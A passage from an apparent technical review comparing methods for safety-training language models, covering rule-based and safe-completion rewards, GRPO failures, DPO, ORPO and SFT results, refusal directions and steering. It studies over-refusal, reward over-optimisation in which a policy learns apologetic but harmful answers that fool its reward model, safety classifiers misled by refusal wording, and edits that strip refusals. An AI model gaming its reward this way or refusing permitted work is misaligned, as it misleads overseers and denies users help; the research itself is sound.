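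Mu and colleagues instead broke the policy down into propositions, simple statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acts as grader and estimates the probability that each one is true. The total reward is

total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

where each p is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. The reward model here had learned only from ratings of helpfulness. The table shows how the rules could correct it on a request that the model should refuse, using invented numbers. The weights are +2 for refusing, +0.5 for a short apology, −1.5 for criticising the user and −4 for forbidden content.

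| Answer | Reward model's score | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the forbidden instructions | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Refuses and lectures the user | 1 | 2 − 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Apologises briefly and refuses | 1 | 2 + 0.5 | 3.5 |

To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known quality to each prompt and penalised the total reward whenever a better answer did not score at least one point higher than a worse one. Setting the weights takes minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 for each type of response. The method needed 518 hand-labelled answers to refine the grader's instructions.

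They then trained three large models by reinforcement learning. Researchers who knew the policy judged the models' answers without knowing which model produced each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Reward | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
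| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules produced a better balance than the human ratings, but not a safer model. Even the model with no safety training had a higher F1 score than the one trained on human ratings, though only 70 prompts in that test called for a firm refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chats, OpenAI's rule grader flagged unsafe content in 31% of answers from the model trained only for helpfulness, 4% from the model trained with the rules, and 0.2% from the model trained on human ratings. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm might therefore choose the human ratings.

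In experiments with a smaller model, Mu and colleagues added the rules to two reward models. One, trained on human safety ratings, favoured refusals too much, and adding the rules cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points. The other was trained on outdated safety data, and adding the rules cut over-refusal by 10 points and also improved safety. A trainer can therefore correct a downloaded reward model without retraining it. The grader has to be accurate, though, because smaller graders led to more over-refusal. The largest judged 94% of the propositions correctly and the smallest only 44%.

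### Weighing severity against helpfulness

Rules like these still sort prompts into those to answer and those to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this sorting can be. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

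Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, bases the reward on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One reward model scores safety from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, with minor violations in between. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gives credit for useful alternatives when the language model can't fulfil the request. The reward is the product of the two scores. The scores below are invented examples for answers to a question about how car thieves work.

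| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with one usable detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Refusal with nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Detailed instructions get no reward, however helpful they are, and the general overview gets the highest reward. But a response with a minor violation can score higher than a perfectly safe refusal, and a refusal with no helpful content scores no higher than the detailed instructions. The design therefore depends on the helpfulness model scoring good refusals highly enough.

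OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise identical versions of a model similar to o4-mini. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

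Safety hardly changed overall, so the main gain was in helpfulness. Automatic grading showed slightly more failures on openly malicious requests for illicit help, although Yuan and colleagues think these were probably less severe. In a separate test on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so their safety training may account for only part of the difference.

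Someone re-aligning a language model with separate helpfulness and safety scores could keep the first and replace only the second. A downloaded reward model that gives one overall score doesn't allow this, because nobody can tell how much of a low score is due to danger and how much to unhelpfulness.

### Competing rewards for reasoning and answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so a trainer can also reward the reasoning and the answer separately. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that safety-trained models often use their reasoning to justify a refusal they would have given anyway. In the paper's tests, several open models rarely considered a harmful course of action, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too.

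On harmful prompts, the SEAR method rewards the model for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. The same moderation service scores both parts for harmfulness. The reward for the reasoning is its harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is one minus its harmfulness score. On harmless prompts, SEAR rewards helpfulness.

Their first attempt added the two rewards together and applied the total to every token. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. When the researchers skipped examples whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful, which defeated the purpose. They solved the problem by calculating separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer,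 so that each reward affects only its own tokens.

In an experiment that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, SEAR scored 0.930 out of 1 on a measure combining resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous. The summed reward scored 0.910, and a reward on the answer alone scored 0.892. The measure is a quadratic mean, so a model can score fairly well by doing well on only one of the two. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, whereas its F1 would be zero.

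In another test, the researchers replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text. On one set of prompts, SEAR's answers then averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the answer-only reward. The advantage is modest, and the method teaches the model to write harmful material before its answer. A company can hide that reasoning from its users, but anyone who runs the weights can read it. The scorer's errors also affect both the reasoning and the answer. If it treats frank medical information as harmful, training rewards the model for exploring that information in its reasoning and then withholding it from the answer.

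### When every sample gets the same score

All these designs work only if the policy produces answers of different quality. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. The table shows groups of four in which a safe answer gets a reward of 1 and an unsafe one gets 0.

| Safe answers in the group | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a safe answer | Advantage of an unsafe answer |
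|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

A single safe answer among three unsafe ones gets a strong push. If that answer is missing, the push disappears, although this is when the model most needs correcting. If the model answers safely with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both kinds is

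1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With four samples, the chance is 88% when p is 0.5, 34% when p is 0.1 and 4% when p is 0.01.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found that this happens often in practice. When they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts, half of the groups of eight contained only unsafe answers. On the hardest prompts, the unsafe answers also became more varied. The researchers attribute this to the entropy bonus, a common addition to the reward that encourages variety. When the answers are all equally unsafe, the bonus spreads probability among them. Suppose the reference model gives two equally unsafe answers with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the bonus and the KL penalty have equal weight, the best policy gives them 67% and 33% of the time.

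Finer scores don't fully solve the problem. If four unsafe answers score 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the last gets an advantage of 1.41, so training makes that unsafe answer more likely.

The remedy, called Beacon, brings back demonstrations by adding the SFT loss on a safe reference answer for each harmful prompt. This gives the model something to learn from even when all its own answers are unsafe. Beacon also discards the samples with the least contrast, rewards usefulness as well as safety on harmless prompts, and applies an extra KL penalty on those prompts only. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The error averages the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

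| Training | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| GRPO | 15.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 12.5% |
| ThinkSafe (SFT) | 4.5% |
| Beacon | 1.9% |

ThinkSafe, the supervised method that supplied Beacon's training data and reference answers, achieved most of the improvement without a reward model. Beacon's other components seem to matter more for over-refusal. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GRPO raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6%, while Beacon kept it at 0.4%. The researchers also tested the components separately, but those figures are hard to interpret because one version has a reported average error of 2.4%, even though its 14.4% over-refusal rate alone would contribute 3.6 points to that average.

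Chen and colleagues used ArmoRM, a downloadable reward model, so most people re-aligning a model can use their remedy. But a downloaded reward model may give nearly the same score to a refusal and a frank answer about drug safety if its makers considered them equally acceptable. Training then gives little guidance on choosing between the two, which is the behavior the user wants to change.

### Refusal wording mistaken for safety

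In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine versions of safety classifiers, models that label answers as harmful or harmless. Some changed their label from harmful to harmless when the researchers added refusal wording to an answer without removing the harmful content. How often this happened varied widely between classifiers, and smaller versions were generally more vulnerable.

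The likely cause is the training data. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 answers to harmful prompts that were labelled as refusals were also labelled "unharmful". A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Classifiers trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers, including explanations of risk and offers of other help, were much less affected. Switching off a small set of internal components linked to the error in seven classifiers cut their average failure rate on one test from 16.4% to 3.4% and largely preserved normal accuracy.

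Feng and colleagues studied classifiers used as filters, not as rewards. A filter that treats refusal wording as evidence of safety misses some harmful answers, but a reward with the same flaw could teach the policy to produce them, because an answer that apologises and then complies would score well. XSTest's partial refusal category covers such answers, so it offers one way to look for the problem. The flaw also matters when the goal is fewer refusals, because the scorer may mark down a careful, direct answer for lacking an apology.

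### Labels that depend on the labeller

A reward model that learns its preference pairs perfectly can still be wrong if the labels are wrong. Lyu and Rahmani built a labelling method that makes each decision traceable (*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, 2026). A language model records facts about the prompt and the answers, such as the topic, whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions and whether each answer is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn these facts into verdicts, and the answer with the better verdict becomes the preferred one in the pair.

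One wrong fact in the record can change which answer in a pair wins. Suppose a student asks how a historical poison worked, and the two answers are an explanation and a refusal. If the request is recorded as not asking for instructions, the explanation counts as helpful and the refusal as unjustified, so the explanation wins. If it is wrongly recorded as asking for them, the explanation counts as harmful and the refusal wins.

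The labelling model often got this kind of fact wrong. Compared with the most common judgement of six human raters, it wrongly found a request for instructions in 43 of 182 usable cases and never missed a real one. On sensitive topics, such errors favour refusals. The model also failed to label 8 of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, responding instead with a refusal or a message of support. OpenAI had used a model without refusal training as its grader, partly because that model identified forbidden content more precisely.

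When the researchers asked the same language model to judge the answers directly, it reversed 93 of 443 labels. Repeating the rule-based method with two other language models reversed 46 and 40 of 465. Lyu and Rahmani stress that these reversals show how much the labels depend on the labeller, not how many labels are wrong.

The choice of labels still affected the trained model. Gemma 4 12B was trained with DPO on the same 443 pairs, once with each set of labels. Its refusal rate on harmless lookalikes was 45.2% before training, fell to 40.5% with the rule-based labels, and stayed at about 45.6% with the judge's. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts in both cases. The pairs were selected with the rule-based method, so the experiment can't show which method is better in general, but it shows that changing only the labels can shift over-refusal by about five percentage points.

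The owner of a recorded dataset can change a rule and recompute every label without running a language model again. A downloaded reward model comes without such a record, so its user can only write new pairs, label them according to their own policy, and count how often the model's rankings differ from those labels.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Over-optimisation happens when training makes the policy produce more of the answers that the reward model overrates. These answers may be very rare at the start. Suppose the reference model in the household-chemicals example refuses 69.9% of the time, gives a safe partial answer 30% of the time, and apologises and then explains how to make a toxic gas 0.1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the refusal 0 and the partial answer 2. Because of the apology, it scores the dangerous answer 5, when its true value is −3.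 The table shows the best policy for different values of β in the KL penalty.

| Training | Dangerous answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| β = 2 | 0.8% | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| β = 1 | 4.8% | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 56% | 3.65 | −0.85 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, and the rare mistake hardly matters. With β at 0.5, the average score more than doubles again, but the policy gives the dangerous answer most of the time, so choosing among these models by score alone would select the worst one.

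A stronger KL penalty delays this but also preserves unwanted refusals. Capping part of the reward limits how much any single answer can earn, though in SEAR's first version the reasoning still grew more harmful than it needed to be. Rules can penalise exploits the trainer already knows about.

A more accurate reward model leaves fewer errors for the model in training to exploit. NVIDIA used a large reward model that writes a comparison of two answers before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier work in which such models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduced the risk of exploitation. The chat model's reasoning still grew much longer during training, even though the reward model scored only the final answer. NVIDIA added a reward for responses that were shorter than the others in their group, which cut length by 30% without reducing accuracy.

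Separate evaluators can reveal over-optimisation after it has happened. Chen and colleagues trained with ArmoRM but measured safety with a different classifier, then repeated the measurement with GPT-6 and human annotators. Beacon's error on Qwen3-8B was about 2% by all three measures, so the model is unlikely to have merely learned to score well with ArmoRM.

These remedies depend on the reward model being right about ordinary answers and wrong only about unusual ones. If its makers had a different idea of safety from the user's, it may be wrong about ordinary answers too. On prompts where the two ideas conflict, training for a higher score makes answers worse from the first step, and a stronger KL penalty only slows the damage. The user then has to change the reward model, by adding rules or retraining it on new pairs.

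## Experiments comparing supervised and preference training on safety

A fair comparison of SFT with preference training would use the same starting model and prompts, test for over-refusal as well as safety, and separate the effect of the scores from the effect of training on the model's own answers. None of the experiments below does all of this. Their results conflict on which method works better, and differences in their data seem to explain much of the conflict.

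### The same prompts, with and without a reward model

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared training methods on the same prompts. It studied reasoning models, which can be much less safe than ordinary chat models of the same size. In the deception category of AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with the same architecture, scored 0.91. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning, scored 0.90 with reasoning off and 0.71 with it on.

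The main SFT experiment used STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety prompts with reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning experiment used the same prompts, but the model wrote its own answers and a downloadable reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored them. The reinforcement learning also included a KL penalty. Other experiments tested SFT on two more safety datasets, R2D-R1 and SafeChain, and a preference method called contrastive pivot optimization (CPO) on R2D-R1.

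The safety columns below show the share of harmful requests each model refused on AIR-Bench, which covers 314 kinds of risk. The reasoning columns show the average score on four maths and science tests.

| Training | Safety, DeepSeek 7B | Reasoning, DeepSeek 7B | Safety, Qwen3-8B | Reasoning, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 54.5 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.25 | 52.7 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
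| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 50.6 | 0.43 | 59.9 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.41 | 52.0 | 0.55 | 64.9 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.59 | 54.5 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.66 | 55.9 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

Both models were safest after reinforcement learning, but it beat the best SFT run by only 0.07 on each. On AttaQ, the lead was 0.02 on one model and 0.03 on the other. SFT on STAR-1 achieved about four fifths of reinforcement learning's improvement on the DeepSeek model and three fifths on Qwen3-8B. The choice of SFT dataset mattered much more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. On the DeepSeek model, the best and worst SFT datasets were 0.34 apart, and SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B clearly less safe than before.

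Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT harms reasoning, which is true of R2D-R1 and SafeChain but not of STAR-1, where SFT left the average unchanged on one model and slightly raised it on the other. Reinforcement learning did at least as well as SFT on every reasoning test except GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where Qwen3-8B scored 58.3 after reinforcement learning and 59.8 after SFT.

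A better argument for reinforcement learning is that it doesn't depend on another model's answers. SFT on STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview. Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits the DeepSeek model because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its answers, and they found that the DeepSeek model predicted the text of STAR-1 better than Granite did. Granite also started with a higher score and so had less room to improve, but the DeepSeek model overtook it after SFT. On Granite, reinforcement learning did better than SFT in most categories.

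The experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the reward model, because the reinforcement learning runs used both scores and the models' own answers, while the SFT runs used neither. SFT on the models' own best-scoring answers (rejection sampling) would have helped to separate the effects of these two differences.

The tests have gaps too. AIR-Bench counts only refusals, and the researchers didn't measure over-refusal. They acknowledge that they also didn't test the models against targeted attacks. The AttaQ answers were graded by a reward model other than the one used in training, which may still favour a model that has learned to produce answers reward models score highly.

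Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the DeepSeek model was at words that signal it is reconsidering its reasoning, such as "wait" and "alternatively". They ran each version on the same text and calculated the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more options. On unsafe prompts, entropy was 0.24 before training, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On competition maths, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They take the larger fall as a sign that SFT makes the model explore too few solutions. However, the lower entropy did not visibly hurt the SFT model's score on those maths problems, which rose slightly from 46.3 to 46.9.

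### Adding rejected answers to the SFT loss

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three methods on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. One was ordinary SFT. Another was SFT on answers that begin with reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about whether the request is safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which adds a comparison to the SFT loss:

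loss = −log p(chosen) + β × [−log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))]

ORPO trains on fixed preference pairs, with no reward model or reference model. Its loss adds a comparison of the two answers' odds to the usual SFT loss. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is an answer's average probability per token. Nguyen and colleagues set β, the weight on the comparison, to 0.1, which keeps its contribution small. If p is 0.5 for the refusal and 0.4 for the harmful answer, the SFT part of the loss is 0.69 and the comparison adds 0.05. Even if p for the harmful answer rises to 0.8, the comparison adds only 0.16.

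The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and on StrongREJECT prompts asked directly or in one of six disguises. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
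| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
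| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO beat ordinary SFT on every measure in all three models. On Llama, ORPO cut attack success on WildJailbreak by about 34 points, compared with 8 for SFT, and caused much less over-refusal. These are the most favourable results for preference training in this section.

SFT with reasoning caused less over-refusal than ORPO in two of the three models. On Gemma, it reduced attack success on StrongREJECT from 72.1% to 7.9% with almost no over-refusal, while the ORPO model refused nearly a third of the safe prompts. The reasoning helped much less on WildJailbreak. In one example, the Llama model reasoned that a disguised request for misinformation was safe, then complied.

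The data also differed between the methods. The two SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 safety prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. ORPO needs a rejected answer for each prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data, which gave 11,179 prompts. This suggests that ORPO trained on far more safety data and few or no ordinary instructions. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra safety data rather than from comparing preferred and rejected answers in the loss.

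ORPO may also have made the models less capable, which could explain part of its lower attack success rates. On 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after SFT with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO. Gemma scored about 53–55% after SFT, 40–44% after SFT with reasoning and 45–47% after ORPO.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. When the researchers ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice on 256 harmless prompts, its responses to 18 of them switched between refusing and complying.

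### Where the model computes its refusals

Nguyen and colleagues also looked inside the models to see whether the training method changes how they refuse. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information at each token. The researchers averaged the internal activity for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction, a pattern of activity that separates the two kinds of prompt.

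In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the training data seems to have a larger effect on how a model refuses than adding rejected answers does. But SFT and ORPO had very different attack success rates, so similar refusal directions don't imply similar robustness.

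To find which components of the model cause a refusal, the researchers replaced a component's activity on a harmful prompt with its activity on a harmless one. They measured how far this moved the model's prediction from refusal towards compliance. A component supports refusal if the effect is positive and works against refusal if it is negative.

The largest effects came from late layers, but the components differed between models:

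| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head works against refusal (−0.33) | One MLP strongly supports refusal (+0.90) | Effects spread across several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | Many components support refusal about equally | A few MLPs matter most, with mixed effects | Many components support refusal about equally |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs support refusal | One late MLP works against refusal (−0.36) | Late MLPs support refusal |

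The Llama attention head also worked against refusal under the other two methods, but less strongly. After SFT, the Llama and Gemma models were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. The link is only a correlation, and for Gemma the ranking of components changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts.

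The researchers then tried to correct the models without further training by adding the refusal direction to their internal activity, which is called steering. The Llama SFT model's score on the knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a steering strength of 5, and to zero at a strength of 10. Steering harmed Gemma much less. Steering its ORPO version away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with only a small rise in attack success. After SFT with reasoning, steering Gemma towards refusal cut attack success by 18.8 points when applied where the refusal direction was strongest, but by only 5.8 points in the layers with the largest effect on the output.

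No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusal spread over many components, safety that could be increased without damaging other abilities, and behaviour that a small edit could correct. The same edit can help one model and ruin another, so anyone adjusting a model after training has to consider how its developer trained it.

### When SFT reaches further into the answer

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with DPO on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B and found an advantage for SFT. The SFT data included recovery examples, like those of Qi and colleagues, that switch from a harmful opening to a refusal.

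In this study, DPO changed the model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens, while SFT with the added examples also changed later ones. The table below shows results for Llama 3 8B, including those for DOOR, a method that Zhao and colleagues propose. The first four rows give attack success rates.

| Test | Before training | SFT | DPO | DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already started harmfully | 54.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 5.5% |
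| Attack text found by automated search (GCG) | 30.7% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| Readable attack text found by search (AutoDAN) | 19.8% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 9.5% |
| Conversation that gradually turns harmful | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 40.9% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 40.7% |

SFT was much more robust than DPO when an answer had already started harmfully, but the two methods differed little on the other attacks. Neither helped much when a conversation gradually turned harmful. DPO did better than SFT on this test with Gemma (44.6% against 50.5%), but it damaged that model's general ability more.

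Zhao and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to its loss. DPO's updates shrink once training has raised the refusal's probability enough relative to the harmful answer's, even if the refusal is still unlikely. Suppose a refusal starts with a probability of 1% and a harmful answer with 50%, and training moves them to 10% and 0.5%. With β = 0.5, the weight on DPO's updates falls from 0.5 to about 0.03, although the model still refuses only one time in ten and gives answers outside the pair 89.5% of the time. The SFT loss would still be 2.3, so SFT would keep raising the refusal's probability.

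DPO even made safe continuations after a harmful opening less likely than in the original model. But the loss function is only part of the explanation, because DPO also produced a more robust model when Zhao and colleagues added harmful openings to its training data. The result supports the earlier finding that well-chosen demonstrations can teach a model to refuse later in an answer, but it doesn't show that SFT on ordinary refusals would do better than DPO.

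DOOR combines SFT on these examples with a separate penalty on harmful answers. It was at least as robust as SFT on every attack in the table and over-refused at about the same rate, which suggests that learning from bad answers is useful when the model also learns directly from good ones. This may help explain why preference training did well in the study by Nguyen and colleagues but less well here. ORPO and DOOR both keep a term that directly raises the probability of the good answer, whereas DPO only compares the two answers. Neither ORPO nor DOOR needs a reward model.

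A weighted version of DOOR uses a preference-trained model to give more weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". This cut attack success to 3.4% after a harmful opening and to 44.7% in conversations that gradually became harmful. However, the model refused 44.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, possibly because some openings in its training data were too short to contain anything harmful.

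### Refusals that came back by accident

Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally restore refusals. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to suppress the refusal direction. They then trained one copy of each edited model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each version refused.

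| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

On average, SFT restored about two thirds of the lost refusals, while RLHF restored almost none. The SFT data came from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of its answers are refusals. That is surprisingly few refusals for such a large change, and the result is evidence against the idea that SFT is always a weak way to change refusals.

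Glass and colleagues warn that the difference may not be due to the methods, because the supervised and RLHF runs used different datasets and settings. OpenOrca contains written refusals for the model to imitate. The RLHF runs used only the prompts from a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, so the model had to produce a refusal itself before the reward model could give it a high score. The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of this dataset, too, worked against the edit. If 0.1% of the prompts are harmful and the edited model refuses 6% of harmful requests, only about six in every 100,000 sampled answers will be refusals of harmful prompts.

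The reward model is unlikely to be the main reason, because Jia and colleagues used the same one and their models became much safer. All the prompts in their reinforcement learning runs concerned safety, and before those runs their models already refused 26% and 40% of harmful requests on AIR-Bench. The RLHF runs here probably had too few harmful prompts and too few refusals to reward.

Glass and colleagues also found that SFT had reversed less than 1% of the edit in every model, so the models were refusing through a different mechanism. This result fits the view that SFT can draw on abilities a model already has, although the researchers didn't identify the mechanism. It also means that inspecting the edited weights won't reveal whether refusals have returned.

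A second experiment tested whether the training data determines which behaviors SFT restores, using an edit that shortened the models' answers. OpenOrca has few examples that directly oppose short answers. The average length fell from 108 to 61 tokens after the edit, and SFT raised it only to 69. All three Llama models kept the change, but SOLAR returned to its original length, so the contents of the data don't fully explain the results.

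The experiment measured refusals of harmful requests, not over-refusal, and the SFT data wasn't designed to make the models safer.

### Three re-aligned models and what their developers report

The experiments above used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Developers have re-aligned much larger models, and three of these provide some evidence that SFT can change refusals substantially. None of their developers reports comparing SFT with reward-model training on the same data, so these cases can't show whether reward-model training would have worked better.

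| | MAI-DS-R1 | R1 1776 | Hermes 4 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Microsoft | Perplexity | Nous Research |
| Starting model | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Training | Post-training on generated reasoning and answers | Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs | SFT |
| Data | About 460,000 examples | 40,000 prompts | About 5 million examples |
| Main reported change | Answers 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics | Matches MAI-DS-R1 in Microsoft's test | Scores 57.1 on a refusal test, compared with 21.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |

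Microsoft post-trained DeepSeek-R1 to create *MAI-DS-R1*, which was meant to answer political questions that R1 had avoided and to give fewer harmful answers. The model card lists 110,000 examples about safety and non-compliance from the dataset used for SFT of Tülu 3, and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where R1 showed bias. According to the Azure catalogue entry, DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers. Microsoft calls the method only "post-training", but training on prompts with generated answers is normally SFT, and neither page mentions a reward model.

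Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* that MAI-DS-R1 answers 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, 2.2 times as many as DeepSeek-R1. This implies that DeepSeek-R1 already answered about 45% of them. It could therefore already produce acceptable answers to many of these prompts, which probably made it easier to train the model to answer more of them.

Microsoft used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages for that test. For harmful requests, it used 320 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and found that MAI-DS-R1 gave fewer harmful answers than DeepSeek-R1 or R1 1776. Its general reasoning was about as good as DeepSeek-R1's. Of the three models, MAI-DS-R1 is the best evidence against the claim that SFT is weak, because its training reduced one kind of refusal and increased another without an obvious loss of ability. But Microsoft was testing its own model, and the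 model card doesn't report over-refusal.

**R1 1776.** Perplexity had the narrower aim of removing political censorship from DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to build a multilingual censorship detector, with which it found 40,000 user prompts. An account of the work on Ollama, a platform for running models, lists collecting factual answers with valid reasoning as one of the hardest parts. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the training as fine-tuning on curated question-answer pairs, which is SFT.

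The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and language models judged whether answers were evasive or overly sanitised. Microsoft's test of R1 1776 against its own model, MAI-DS-R1, is more useful. R1 1776 answered as many of the blocked questions as MAI-DS-R1 did, although Perplexity had used less than a tenth as many training examples. This result also counts against the claim that SFT is weak, at least for making a model answer questions it used to avoid.

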